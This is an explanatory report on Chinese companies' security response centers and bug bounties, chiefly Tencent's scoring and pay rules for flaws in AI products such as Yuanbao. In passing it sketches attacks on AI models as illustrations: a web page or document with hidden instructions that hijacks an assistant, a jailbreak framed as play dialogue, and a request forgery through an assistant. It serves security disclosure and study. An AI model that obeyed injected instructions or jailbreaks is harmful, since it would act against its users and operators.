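# Security response centers and vulnerability rewards for large models at Chinese technology companies

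## How Chinese companies receive vulnerability reports, and what can go wrong in a large model

A security response center (SRC) is the office and website through which a Chinese technology company receives outsiders' reports of security flaws in its products. Its staff check each report, pass the genuine ones to the engineers responsible, and reward the people who sent them. This is a form of bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports, but a center usually does other security work too. Tencent, the company behind the messaging apps WeChat and QQ, says the daily work of its center (TSRC) includes monitoring threats, helping developers with repairs, and tracing the source of attacks.

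Outsiders who look for flaws in order to report them are called white hats, in Chinese as in English. *Are China's 'Ethical Hackers' Cyber Heroes or Criminals?* (Lin and McFarland, 2016) reports that Yuan Wei, who became the best known of them when police arrested him in 2016, was an information security director at a home-appliance retailer and hunted flaws in the evenings. Others work in professional research labs, and some of those have to give their employer up to half of a bounty, according to an anonymous source in *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024). Money is not their only motive. In TMTPost's *A Glimpse Of The Life Of Chinese Hackers* (2016), a man who handled hackers' reports for a smartphone maker says his firm paid no cash but gave certificates and helped reporters get an international serial number for their flaw, which is useful when looking for a job.

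The route a report takes is much the same as in any bug bounty, and Tencent's *TSRC 漏洞处理和评分标准* (2025), the center's standard for handling and scoring flaws, lays it out with deadlines:

- The white hat opens an account and files a report, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the attack.
- Staff confirm receipt within one working day and begin triage. Is the flaw real, does it affect Tencent, and has anyone reported it already? Only the first reporter earns points, and a flaw already public earns none.
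- Staff then give the flaw a severity grade, from critical down to none, and a score. They allow themselves three working days for the worst kinds, such as a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a server, and seven for most others.
- The product team repairs it, usually within 24 hours for critical and high-risk flaws and within seven working days for low-risk ones. Apps take longer, because a fix has to wait for the next release.
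- The white hat can check the repair and dispute it. Tencent pays in "security coins", which the white hat exchanges for cash or gifts, and the number depends on the score and on how important the product is.

Most disputes start at triage, because reporters cannot see how the company grades their reports and have to trust the result. Tencent's FAQ denies that its gifts buy silence and that staff mark reports "ignored" and then quietly fix the flaws. Such disputes also happen outside China. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, cites earlier research in which bounty hunters complain of slow replies, disagreements over severity and too little feedback.

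### Company offices and the site that went around them

Tencent published its first scoring standard on 30 October 2012. Its ranking of contributors goes back to 20 May of that year, so the center seems to have been counting reports for some months before it published rules for scoring them. Tencent issued twelve versions of the standard in three years, then none between October 2015 and May 2020. Tencent had a foreign precedent in China, where Microsoft had begun setting up a branch of its own Security Response Center in 2007.

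The online retailer JD.com opened its center after a dispute of the kind these centers were meant to prevent. According to TMTPost, a customer named Jia Wei found a vulnerability in April 2011 that exposed users' personal information and passwords. He told the company, which promised to fix it. Eight months later he found it was still there and published it. He then offered to repair it himself if JD hired him as a consultant for 2.4 million yuan. JD went to the police, alleging blackmail and intrusion, and Jia spent more than a month in detention. Both sides had some reason to feel wronged. They had no agreed channel, price or deadline for reports, so neither could easily tell whether Jia's offer was a clumsy job application or extortion.

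Other firms, including the antivirus company Qihoo 360, built their own centers. The industry now has a common code of conduct for testing, and Tencent requires people who report vulnerabilities to follow both that code and its own.

Jia had published his finding on WooYun, an independent site that Fang Xiaodun, a former head of security at the search company Baidu, founded with Meng De in May 2010. Unlike the company offices, WooYun let a white hat file a report about almost any organisation, whether or not it had invited testing. If the organisation did not claim the report and work with the white hat on a repair within 45 days, the report went public. On HackerOne, an American company that hosts bug bounties for others, each client decides when its program starts, what is in scope and whether anyone may publish. According to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber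 defenses*, WooYun covered about seventy times as many organisations as the 99 that then ran public programs on HackerOne.

White hats on the site earned mostly prestige, although that was starting to change. Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* reports an early count of 3,254 researchers and 16,446 flaws. Many of the organisations, especially smaller websites, were not prepared to deal with the reports they received, so under the 45-day rule a flaw could become public before they had fixed it. Penn State researchers who studied the site noted that publication increased the risk to unprepared organisations but might also pressure them into acting.

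WooYun's weakness was legal. Chinese criminal law punishes unauthorised access to data on computer systems with up to three years in prison, even when the intentions are good. An official at a Ministry of Public Security assessment center told Lin and McFarland that the key factor was advance authorisation. Companies that registered with WooYun signed an agreement permitting tests, but the site also accepted reports about organisations that had not signed one.

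Even a company's signed authorisation may not have protected a researcher from arrest. In December 2015 Yuan Wei reported a flaw in the dating site Jiayuan through WooYun. Jiayuan fixed it within days and thanked him. In January its parent company told Beijing police that someone had stolen users' data, and on 8 March 2016 police arrested Yuan. Server logs showed that 11 addresses made more than 4,400 requests on the day of the alleged attack and that 932 pieces of data were read. Yuan had tested the site that same day. Jiayuan's chief executive argued that the company could not have known whether the person who reported the flaw was also the thief, because WooYun never passed on that person's contact details. Yuan's family replied that WooYun had sent them proof of Jiayuan's authorisation.

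WooYun went offline on 19 July 2016. A notice the next day said the site would return after an upgrade, but it never did. Police detained Fang and about nine other senior members. Accounts differ slightly on the order of events. Paganini (2016), in *China*, puts the arrests on 22 July, three days after the site went dark. That would fit the claim of unnamed sources in IBTimes UK's *China arrests ethical hacker organisation Wooyun's founder* that members took the site down themselves as a precaution. The police gave no specific charges at the time, and the reason for these events remains unclear. The Yuan case is a possible cause, but WooYun denied any connection when journalists asked, as Davidson (2016) reports in *Dark Times Ahead for Chinese White Hats*. Vulbox, the second-largest reporting platform, stopped accepting reports at about the same time.

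The response centers were already running when WooYun closed. The closure removed the main place where a white hat could set a deadline for a company that had not invited reports. Commercial platforms filled much of the gap. They organise crowdsourced testing (*zhongce*), in which many invited or registered white hats test a named product for a limited time. One of the largest, Butian, was already operating under Qihoo 360 in 2016 and now belongs to Qi An Xin, a security company that split from Qihoo 360 in 2019. These platforms get the client's consent before testing begins, which gives white hats better legal protection than WooYun could and lets the company control what they examine.

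### What can go wrong in a large model

Companies did not design these arrangements with language models in mind. A chatbot or AI assistant is still largely ordinary software, with accounts, servers and a database. It can fail in all the ways other software can, and the model adds several more.

- An ordinary web or server flaw. By changing a number in the page address, a user of a chatbot's website can read a stranger's conversations.
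- Prompt injection: instructions hidden in material a model reads, which the model follows against the interest of its user or operator. Someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, invisible text on the page directs it to send the user's contacts to a third party, and it does so.
- A jailbreak: input by which a user gets a model to ignore its own content rules. A user asks for forbidden instructions as dialogue in a play, and the model writes them out.
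- Data leakage. The model gives out information it should hold back, such as a private person's phone number that happened to be in its training text.
- Model theft, which researchers usually call extraction. A rival puts an enormous number of questions to a paid model and trains a cheap imitation on the answers.
- Runaway consumption of computing power. A short request sends an assistant into a loop that does not end, and the operator pays for the computing.
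- False output, or hallucination. A shopping assistant invents a refund policy and a customer relies on it.

Companies divide these problems into security flaws and content-safety flaws. A security flaw lets someone gain data, access or control they should not have. A content-safety flaw makes a model produce text or images it is meant to refuse, without any breach of data or access. The web flaw, the leaked phone number and the hijacked assistant are security flaws. The jailbroken play is a content-safety flaw because the user obtained unpleasant content without breaking into anything.

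Some problems don't fit neatly into either category. Runaway consumption gives the attacker nothing, but it can take a service down, which security teams have always treated as their responsibility. False output often involves neither an attacker nor a refusal rule. Jailbreaks can also move from one category to the other. If the model can run code or look up customer records, a user who gets it to ignore its rules may obtain those records, and the result of the jailbreak is then what matters. Whether a report counts can therefore depend on what the company has connected the model to.

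Tencent's own standard for now excludes content risks that aren't caused by a security flaw. Western firms mostly do something similar. When the policies that Piao and colleagues studied dealt with AI, they put model extraction in scope 90% of the time, prompt injection 71%, jailbreaks 27% and hallucination 17%. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI risks, so these figures describe a minority.

Piao and colleagues describe two views on whether AI flaws need their own rules, without choosing between them. One is that they do, because they are a new kind of flaw that exploits rules a system has inferred from data, not instructions a programmer wrote. The other is that only the outcome matters, so existing bounty rules already cover a command that leaks sensitive data, whether it exploited a database or a language model. The second view is simpler to administer and probably right for leaks and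 hijacked assistants, but it is little help with jailbreaks, where the output is itself the harm.

### When is a model broken?

A flaw in ordinary software is a place where the code permits something it should not. The attack works again given the same input under the same conditions, and an engineer can find the faulty line and change it. A language model picks its words by probability, so it can refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, and no single line of code causes the failure.

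This causes trouble at each step of the report's path, starting with triage. Tencent downgrades or ignores reports that its staff cannot reproduce reliably, and scores nothing above medium without a working, repeatable demonstration. This rule is sensible for a web server but can miss real attacks on a chatbot. If an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts, a staff member who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing (0.98 to the tenth power) and would then close the report in good faith, while an attacker with a script would try it a thousand times.

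It is also hard to decide how many flaws a set of jailbreaks represents. Tencent generally treats several similar flaws from one source as a single flaw, with some extra reward. Every jailbreak of a given model arguably comes from one source, the model, so under a strict reading Tencent would pay for the first and group the rest with it. Under a loose reading it would pay for every rewording, and rewordings are easy to produce. More training or an output filter can make a jailbreak rarer without showing that it is gone, and Tencent scores a flaw that survives its repair as a new report. A company that accepted jailbreaks on these terms could keep paying for the same weakness indefinitely. Cost may explain the exclusion of jailbreaks at least as well as any definition of security does.

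Vendors can also fail to respond. Piao and colleagues recount that Boucher and colleagues reported to several commercial providers of language software that text containing invisible characters could mislead their models. Boucher's group heard little back, and most providers made no fix at the time.

For a white hat who finds a flaw in a Chinese AI product, it matters which of these flaws the company accepts, what it pays, which tests it permits, what the reporter may say afterwards, and who else learns of the flaw. Since September 2021, the Vulnerability Regulations have required providers of network products to report flaws to the government, and Benincasa writes that the data Butian collects reaches the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency.

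## Tencent's published rules for AI products

Tencent answers most of these questions in its scoring standard. Version 3.5 took effect on 27 June 2025 and was still current in July 2026. Tencent pays its highest rates for flaws in its "core products". The first two on that list are Yuanbao, its chatbot, and Yuanqi, its tool for building AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks for a user). WeChat is third. But Tencent pays nothing for problems that many people would think of as a chatbot going wrong. It excludes content risks that no security flaw has caused, such as getting a model to produce improper speech, and "problems related to model prompts and response content".

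Tencent can place Yuanbao in its top reward tier and still exclude some reports about it, because it sets the tier by product and the exclusions by fault. Yuanbao is an app and a website with logins, servers and stored conversations, and a flaw in any of those earns the top rate. Tencent multiplies a report's severity points by that rate. An excluded report gets no points, so Tencent pays nothing for it, whatever the product.

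Tencent gives no reason for the exclusion, but part of the explanation may be that other people at the company deal with content. *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重* (赵广立, 2026) reports a September 2026 speech by Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice-president and the company's editor-in-chief. Zhu described a firewall that checks the input and output of Tencent's model applications for prompt injection, abuse of computing power and unauthorised use of interfaces. He separately described a set of risk-control platforms that filter content. The reward rules make a similar distinction, though a conference speech is weak evidence about who does what inside a company.

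An incident from February 2026 falls on the content side of that line. According to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026), Yuanbao produced abuse when users asked it for New Year greeting images. Tencent apologised, blamed abnormal output in a multi-turn conversation, and said it had corrected the problem. The incident involved no attack, and under Tencent's reward rules a white hat who had reported the fault beforehand would have received no reward.

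### What a flaw is worth

Tencent sorts accepted flaws into four grades and gives each grade a band of points. It multiplies the points by a coefficient, which depends on the grade and on the product's tier, to get a number of security coins worth 5 yuan each. In yuan, with the coefficients in brackets, the payments are:

| Grade | Points | Other products | Key products | Core products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
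| Low | 1–2 | 20–40 (×4) | 60–120 (×12) | 110–220 (×22) |
| Medium | 3–5 | 75–125 (×5) | 270–450 (×18) | 525–875 (×35) |
| High | 6–8 | 330–440 (×11) | 2,700–3,600 (×90) | 4,020–5,360 (×134) |
| Critical | 9–10 | 810–900 (×18) | 8,640–9,600 (×192) | 12,870–14,300 (×286) |

A critical flaw in Yuanbao that scores 9 points earns 9 × 286 = 2,574 coins, or 12,870 yuan. That is nearly sixteen times what the same flaw earns in a lowest-tier product such as Tencent Maps, where it pays 9 × 18 = 162 coins, or 810 yuan. A critical flaw in Tencent Maps can pay less than a medium one in Yuanbao.

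Under Tencent's *[TPSA18-1]TSRC Temporary Reward Regulations (applicable only to International Plans)* from 2018, any critical flaw earned 1,080 to 1,200 coins, and only the extra cash depended on the product. Tencent switched to new coefficients in May 2020. Compared with 2018, the minimum for a critical flaw is now more than twice as high in a core product and 85% lower in a minor one.

The severity grade affects the payment almost as much as the tier does. If a reviewer gives a flaw in Yuanbao 6 points instead of 5, the payment rises from 875 yuan to 4,020 yuan, so it is not surprising that reporters argue about severity.

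On top of the coins, Tencent offers several extras:

- Up to 5,000 yuan for a well-written report, for instance one with a script that repeats the attack in a single click.
- At least 30,000 yuan after tax for a high-quality report of a critical flaw in a core product, or 10,000 to 30,000 yuan if the product is in the middle tier.
- At least 5,000 yuan after tax for a novel approach, or for a finding with wide impact, that makes an outstanding contribution to Tencent's security.
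- Annual awards, and whatever a product team chooses to add during a campaign.

A well-documented critical flaw in Yuanbao could therefore bring 12,870 + 30,000 = 42,870 yuan, or nearly 48,000 with the full prize for report quality. A white hat can calculate only the first 12,870 yuan in advance, because the rest is discretionary. Tencent makes the larger awards each month based on the quality of the reports, with no limit on their number, and may make none in some months.

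Tencent Cloud's AI and big-data services are in the middle tier, below its computing, storage and network services, which are core products. Several of Tencent's AI products are newer than the standard. According to headlines on DoNews' *腾讯AI*, Tencent was testing QClaw in March 2026, an assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through WeChat or QQ. ClawPro, an agent platform for companies, followed in early April. Later that month Tencent was testing Marvis, which operates a Windows PC on plain-language instructions.

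Tencent says it keeps updating its list of core products, but the published versions include none of these products. ClawPro presumably counts as cloud AI. A critical flaw in Marvis could earn 12,870 yuan or 810 yuan, depending on how Tencent classifies the product. Marvis controls a whole computer, so it is arguably where Tencent should most want reports. Tencent PC Manager, a core product, has included a sandbox for confining AI agents since March 2026. Flaws in the sandbox therefore qualify for a top published rate, but Tencent has published no clear rate for some of the agents that might run inside it.

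### Three reports about Yuanbao

A white hat who gets Yuanbao to write banned speech by presenting the request as dialogue in a play would not earn a reward, since Tencent gives improper speech as an example of what it won't accept. Tencent also rewards "security intelligence", which includes new attack techniques that help it defend against high-risk harm, and grades those techniques as medium. Its examples are new kinds of denial-of-service attack and of web shell (a hidden remote control left on a server). A white hat might be able to submit a new jailbreak technique under this heading, but a reviewer could easily refuse it on the grounds that improper speech is not a security harm.

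If a white hat uploaded a document with hidden instructions and Yuanbao, on reading it, ran the white hat's commands on a Tencent server, the attack would match the first entry under "critical", which is taking control of a Tencent server, and Tencent does not limit the methods. The exclusion might still apply. Its first half is limited to content risks with no underlying security flaw, but its second half, on prompts and responses, has no such limit, and prompt injection is a problem with prompts.

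A narrower reading of the clause seems much more likely, although a reviewer could apply the broader one. When one flaw leads to another, Tencent scores the worst harm they cause together. In its example, a weak administrator password eventually lets an attacker run commands, and Tencent scores this only as command execution. An injected prompt that led to the same result would be scored the same way. Zhu also grouped prompt injection with technical threats, separately from content. Tencent probably meant the second half of the exclusion for other reports, such as those about wrong answers or users who extract the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model).

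Many assistants are designed to run code in a sandbox, isolated from everything else. Tencent gives no score for behaviour that is part of a product's design, so a white hat would probably have to show that the commands escaped the sandbox or reached something valuable inside it. The standard does not mention sandboxes.

In a milder version of this attack, known as server-side request forgery, the hidden text makes the assistant fetch a page from inside Tencent's own network. Tencent's scoring here is unusually exact. A white hat gets 3 points if nothing comes back, 4 if only an image does, 6 for part of the page and 7 for all of it. Tencent scores these flaws at the middle tier whatever the product, so retrieving a full page through Yuanbao pays 7 × 90 × 5 = 3,150 yuan, compared with 4,690 under the core coefficient. Tencent provides a test page so that white hats can prove the flaw without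 touching anything sensitive, and it forbids scanning the internal network.

The last report concerns other users' conversations. The white hat changes a number in a web address and a stranger's chat appears. This is an ordinary web flaw, so the exclusion does not apply, but the grade could be almost anything:

- Critical, if it is a serious leak of information that affects the security of users' identities. Tencent limits this to WeChat, QQ, the game Honor of Kings and later platforms of the same size. Whether Yuanbao is big enough is for Tencent to decide.
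- High, if the leak exposes at least three kinds of sensitive personal data and more than 10,000 records. Tencent's list of sensitive data includes names, identity numbers, contact details and medical information, but not conversations. Below these thresholds the reviewers use their judgement.
- High as well, if the flaw lets the white hat do everything the other user can do.
- Medium, if it is an ordinary leak. Medium is also the ceiling for unauthorised access through a single interface of an unimportant function.

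Possible payments range from 525 to 14,300 yuan. Conversations are the main thing a chatbot stores, so this function is hard to call unimportant, and "high" seems the right grade if the flaw exposes every user's chats. That is difficult to prove, because a white hat cannot collect 10,000 conversations as evidence. Tencent refuses to score reports from anyone who steals user data and reserves the right to take legal action. The safe course is to open two accounts, read one's conversations from the other, and argue from the numbering pattern that other users' chats are exposed too.

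It is less clear how the rules apply when the model itself reveals the stranger's chat in reply to a cleverly worded question. The harm is the same, but the fault now lies in "response content". A private phone number that a model repeats from its training text raises the same problem. If Tencent judges reports by the result of an attack, it should accept both. But the literal wording of the exclusion allows it to refuse them, and Tencent reserves the right of final interpretation of the standard.

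The score also depends on how much a victim has to do before an attack works, and Tencent puts any attack that needs two or more steps in the hardest category. Opening a poisoned document and then asking Yuanbao to summarise it arguably counts as two steps. If so, many prompt injections aimed at other users would lose points, even though summarising documents is an everyday use of a chatbot.

### Proof, deadlines and other people's software

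Tencent rates a flaw no higher than medium if the report lacks a stable, repeatable demonstration. In a core product, an injection that runs code on a server but works only some of the time would therefore earn at most 875 yuan, against at least 12,870 for one that works every time. Tencent does not define "stable", whereas OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hijacked agents in its safety bounty if the attack works at least half the time.

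Tencent's standard comes closest to setting a reproducibility threshold in its rule on attacks that rely on guessing, such as guessing a code of six or more digits. Tencent marks these down or ignores them if the white hat cannot repeat them within a short time. An injection that succeeds once in fifty attempts should pass under this rule, because it has an even chance of succeeding within about 35 attempts, which a script can make quickly. A six-digit code, by comparison, has a million possibilities. However, Tencent has not said that it would apply the rule this way.

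A white hat can reduce the risk of a lower score by documenting the attack well. The quality prize rewards, among other things, a list of the inputs already tried and logs of the results, which are useful evidence for an attack that works intermittently. For example, a log of 200 attempts with 30 successes gives the reviewer something to check even if the first few tries fail. If Tencent marks the report down, the white hat has five working days after the scoring to explain or add proof, after which the score stands.

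Tencent promises a verdict within three working days on flaws of any severity in its core business, so reports about Yuanbao and Yuanqi should not have to wait the usual seven. Its target repair times run from 24 hours to seven working days, with three for a medium flaw. These are reasonable for a faulty web page, but they may not suit a weakness in a model, where a new filter might be ready in a day but retraining would take much longer. Tencent makes a general allowance for difficult repairs but sets no separate timetable for model weaknesses.

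Tencent has also stopped accepting general flaws in third-party software. It tells white hats to report those to the software's developer and to the national vulnerability platforms, and accepts them only if they affect a Tencent product, which the report should name. This affects newer agents such as QClaw, which Tencent built on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that it also sponsors, according to DoNews. A flaw in OpenClaw itself would go to OpenClaw's developers, and Tencent would consider only a report showing that QClaw inherits it.

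Tencent ignores reports of flaws in basic components that became public less than three months ago if its staff already know about them and are rolling out the fix. AI agents rely heavily on open-source code that changes quickly, so a white hat may work to show that a Tencent product is vulnerable and get no reward because the fix was already under way.

Tencent gives no points for flaws in third-party applications on its open platforms, and Yuanqi exists to let other people build such applications. A flaw in Yuanqi that exposes every agent on it should count as a core-product flaw. If one customer connects an agent to a private database and leaves it open to strangers, that is probably the customer's problem. The standard has no test for cases in between, such as an unsafe default setting that thousands of customers never change.

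### The English rules

Researchers outside China will more likely read Tencent's *Bounty Policy* (2025). It too lists Yuanbao and Yuanqi first among the core products, but its twelve main categories of accepted flaw are all traditional, such as database injection, exposed administration panels and large leaks of users' information. The longer list of things Tencent won't accept doesn't mention AI either. Tencent last updated the page on 24 November, five months after version 3.5, but did not add that version's exclusion.

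A foreign white hat with a jailbreak therefore gets no warning that Tencent is unlikely to pay. The closest rule is a general sentence in which Tencent says that any reproducible issue that substantially affects its users' security is "likely to be in scope". An injected document that runs code on a server would meet that standard. The banned play almost certainly would not, since it makes no user less secure. The results may well be the same in both languages, but English readers have to infer a rule that is written out in Chinese.

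The English policy is stricter in some ways. Tencent pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the issue, while the Chinese rules allow for a lower grade. Testers may use only their own accounts unless another user has agreed in writing. Actions that could harm users, such as denial of service, disqualify a report, so it is risky to test whether a short request can send an assistant into an endless loop. Under the Chinese standard, remote denial of service is a medium-severity flaw, and free, unlimited use of Tencent's cloud servers is a high-severity one if its value exceeds 5,000 yuan. A white hat who found a way to use Tencent's AI services without paying could try to argue for the same rating.

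Tencent also pays foreign reporters differently, through the European bounty platform YesWeHack. It has done so since at least April 2023, when it posted instructions in *Receiving bounties for valid reports* (Tencent, 2023). On its YesWeHack page, Tencent (2026) offers fixed rewards for flaws in core products of $30 for low severity, $100 for medium, $600 for high and $5,000 for critical. For everything else in scope, the rewards are $20, $50, $400 and $1,200.

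At about seven yuan to the dollar, the core rates for foreign reporters fall within the Chinese bands for low, medium and high flaws. For a critical flaw in Yuanbao, a foreign reporter can expect about 35,000 yuan. A Chinese reporter can count on 12,870 yuan, or 42,870 with a monthly award.

The gap is much wider for minor products, because the English price list has only two tiers and the lower one is close to the middle tier of the Chinese list. For example, Tencent names QQ Music among the non-core products in English, so a critical flaw there pays $1,200, or about 8,400 yuan. The Chinese standard puts the assets of Tencent's separately listed music subsidiary in the bottom tier, where a critical flaw pays 810 to 900 yuan before any discretionary extras.

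The maximum reward for foreign researchers has fallen since 2020, however. SecurityWeek's *Tencent Partners With HackerOne for Bug Bounty Program* reported a maximum of $15,000 that year, three times the present one. YesWeHack's page listed just 15 reports in August 2026, but Tencent imports only eligible reports there, so the number does not show how many people tried.

### Campaigns

Tencent could still reward AI flaws outside its standing rules, through a campaign with a fixed end date. Its product teams can set extra rewards for such events, and they publish the terms beforehand. In Tencent's *[TPSA20-22] With bounties up to USD$140,000!* (2020), the company invited white-hat hackers to attack its operating system for servers and connected devices from 8 June to 31 December, and offered up to $140,000 for a single flaw.

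Tencent seems to have no public equivalent for Yuanbao, Yuanqi or any of its other AI products. The notices on the home page of its English site date from 2021 and 2022, and none concerns AI. Tencent may run undisclosed tests by invitation.

Private tests of that kind could affect people who are not in them. Tencent does not accept reports through the ordinary channel about a system or type of flaw that is undergoing crowdsourced testing or a special clean-up, and it leaves the details to the reviewer's reply. A white hat could spend a week on a prompt injection in Yuanbao, file it correctly, and then learn that Tencent had temporarily stopped accepting such reports.

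## What other Chinese companies accept and pay for

Tencent's rules are unusual in explicitly excluding problems with prompts and responses. Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance publish reward rules in English on foreign bug bounty platforms, but those rules don't mention AI models. The best-known model developers and most of the other large firms have no known public reward rules for AI flaws.

The companies may still act on reports about their models. Alibaba, Ant and ByteDance each have a security response center in China, whose terms may treat AI products differently from the English rules. Any company can also pay invited white hats without announcing it.

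### Chinese centers and foreign platforms

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models, has taken vulnerability reports through both HackerOne and its own response center since 2018. Its HackerOne program opened that September and covered nearly all its websites and network devices. The reward for a valid report was a metal "challenge coin". HackerOne noted that Alibaba also ran its own bug bounty, which belonged to the Alibaba Security Response Center (ASRC). *Alibaba*, ASRC's profile for the 2019 security conference HITB GSEC, lists the "Threat Bounty Program" first among the center's daily tasks.

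Alibaba now pays cash on HackerOne too, but for a shorter list of assets. Under its latest rules there, dated 7 July 2023, Alibaba directs white hats to ASRC to report flaws in its open-source projects and in assets that only the earlier program covered. It pays $2,500 to $3,250 for a critical flaw in a "core" product (one related to buyers, sellers, trades or shops) and $1,000 to $1,300 for a critical flaw in anything else. A medium flaw earns $50 to $150.

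Alibaba's rules name no AI product. If Alibaba added some, Taobao Wenwen, a shopping chatbot that uses Qwen, would presumably count as "core" because it deals with buyers and shops. Quark, an AI assistant, would not, even though it serves more than 200 million people in China. Tencent, by contrast, puts its general-purpose chatbot first.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, looked for a reward program covering Alibaba's models in December 2025. Its *Alibaba Transparency Report* records no information on an AI bug bounty, a process for reporting model flaws, or legal protection for people who study them. Alibaba would have earned a point for stating that it had no such bounty, so its score of zero reflects a lack of disclosure and doesn't prove that ASRC refuses these reports. Alibaba offers a safe harbor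 on HackerOne, but CRFM counts only promises that extend to AI flaws.

Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, advertises on the foreign platform YesWeHack but accepts reports only through the portal of its own response center, AntSRC. A white hat puts the tag "YWH" in the report's title, Ant's staff assess the report, and Ant then invites the white hat to a private YesWeHack program to collect the reward. Ant Group's *Bug Bounty Program*, last updated on 29 May 2026, covers seven named websites for payments, lending and banking, plus any other application found on the AntSRC portal. Those other applications could include AI products, but Ant doesn't name any.

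Ant pays $2,500 for a critical flaw. It can add a bonus of $1,337 to $31,337, at its discretion, for the worst ones, such as those that leak large numbers of user accounts or give an attacker control of an important server. The largest bonus is about six times what Tencent offers foreign researchers for a critical flaw in a core product.

A white hat who reports to Alibaba on HackerOne can talk to both companies' staff in the report, while Ant keeps the record of a report to AntSRC. If there is a dispute with Alibaba, HackerOne therefore has an outside record of the exchange.

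ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs separate programs for different products and markets. TikTok has been on HackerOne since October 2020 (TikTok, 2024). At launch, it offered up to $14,800 for a critical flaw, according to Security Affairs' *TikTok launched a public bug bounty program*. Its current rules, dated 23 February 2026, list severity grades without dollar amounts. Lark, ByteDance's office software for customers outside China, has its own HackerOne program. Lark's rules, dated 22 January 2026, give a typical reward range of $100 to $5,000 and state that there is no upper limit.

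Neither set of rules names an AI product. ByteDance's main chatbot, Doubao, is for users in China, so the company's Chinese center is the natural place to report a flaw in it. The reward for such a report is unclear.

Anyone who reports to TikTok or Lark also agrees that the material will go to TikTok USDS Joint Venture, a separate company that checks and repairs flaws affecting systems in the United States. Lark added this condition in January 2026. The condition covers sharing with an American company, whereas foreign researchers often worry about which Chinese authorities will see their reports.

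### How these rules would treat an AI flaw

Companies wrote the rules above for websites and apps, but the rules mostly grade a flaw by its consequences, which helps a white hat who finds a serious prompt injection. Suppose a document shared in Lark hijacks an AI assistant and lets the white hat run code on a Lark server. Lark lists running code on a server as a critical flaw and does not limit the methods. Like Alibaba and TikTok, it excludes attacks that need unlikely behaviour from the victim, but asking an assistant to summarise a document is normal.

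The payment would depend heavily on where the code ran. Alibaba rates code execution no higher than "high" if it happens outside its production systems, such as on a cloud server, and no higher than "medium" if it happens on a test server. If a reviewer treated an assistant's sandbox as a test environment, taking control of it would earn at most $150.

The four programs would probably reject jailbreak reports, even without a rule about them. All four exclude "self-XSS", an attack in which a user can run malicious script only in their own browser. A jailbreak that shows forbidden text only to the person who asked for it looks similar, since nobody else's account or data is at risk. The comparison is imperfect, because the user might use a working phishing kit from the chat on other people. But rules for web flaws don't grade that kind of harm, so a reviewer would have little basis for a payment.

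A hurried reviewer might also apply some older exclusions to prompt injection, though they weren't aimed at language models. Ant won't pay for "content/text injections", which to web testers means making a page display an attacker's words. TikTok and Lark exclude text injection if the report doesn't show how it could be used to attack someone. It would help for a white hat reporting a prompt injection to start with the stolen data or the executed command.

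A white hat who finds a web flaw that exposes a stranger's conversation may not be paid for it. Lark requires proof that an attacker could feasibly learn the identifier of someone else's data, and it rejects reports that rely on guessing it. Its example is a 19-character identifier, for which an attacker would have to try 10^19 combinations. TikTok also doesn't pay for every such flaw if the identifiers are unpredictable. Web services often give conversations long random identifiers, so a white hat might need to find a second flaw that reveals them to be paid for the first.

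This is defensible, since an attack that nobody can carry out is not urgent. But a server that never checks who is making a request is still faulty, and identifiers leak in ordinary ways, such as when people paste links into emails.

### Baidu, 360, Huawei and the model developers

Baidu and 360 have long had response centers, but neither is known to have published a reward rule for AI flaws. Both firms have security staff who study the subject. Gao's *LLM应用安全探索* ("Exploring the security of LLM applications") is a slide deck from Baidu's internal attack team, hosted on the site of 360's center. Gao begins with the law, including the Chinese rules that bar generative AI services from producing content such as incitement to subvert the state, obscenity and harmful false information. A provider that finds illegal content has to stop generating it. A jailbreak can therefore be a compliance problem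 for a Chinese company as well as an embarrassment, which may be another reason not to pay for jailbreak reports from the security team's reward budget.

360's own published catalogue, *大模型安全漏洞报告* ("Report on security vulnerabilities in large models"), starts with problems in the model itself, including data poisoning (planting harmful material in the training data), backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and adversarial attacks. These would be hard to reward. An outsider who sees a chatbot misbehave can rarely show that someone poisoned its training data, which only the developer has.

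The cloud companies also treat model flaws as security risks when they sell protection. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Red Teaming* service tests customers' models and agents for prompt injection and data leakage before deployment. Volcano Engine's *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), a white paper on generative AI security from ByteDance's cloud business, has separate headings for compliance, data privacy and the risks of generative AI itself. Both companies therefore know about these risks, yet their English bounty rules have no AI categories. A likely reason is that the rules have changed little since the companies wrote them for shops and video apps.

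Huawei handles some reports of AI vulnerabilities through the software project concerned. For MindStudio, its set of tools for building AI applications, people report vulnerabilities by opening an issue in the project's tracker. A specialist manages the reports, and staff aim to analyse each one within three working days. The project does not appear to advertise a reward. Huawei's consumer business publicly thanks people who find flaws in its products, and may also pay some of them. Its 2025 list credits independent hackers, a professional laboratory and researchers at Xidian and Hainan universities, and gives the catalogue number of each flaw.

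DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai abroad), Moonshot and MiniMax, younger companies known mainly for their models, are not known to run public reward programs. MiniMax has a *Security Policy* for OpenRoom, one of its open-source projects. The company asks people to email reports to the maintainers instead of posting publicly, and promises an acknowledgement within 48 hours and a detailed response within five business days. Reporters get credit in the announcement of the fix.

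A company without a bounty may still act quickly. When the security firm Wiz told DeepSeek about a serious exposure in its systems, DeepSeek "promptly secured the exposure", according to Wiz, as quoted in Brodsky's *DeepSeek's rise prompts essential security dialogue*. But Wiz is a well-known firm whose findings make the news. An unknown white hat who writes to a general contact address has much less leverage and, without published rules, no assurance that the company will reply or won't report them to the police.

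The public position looks like this:

| Company or product | Where to report | AI products named | Flaws in the model itself | Top reward | Date of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
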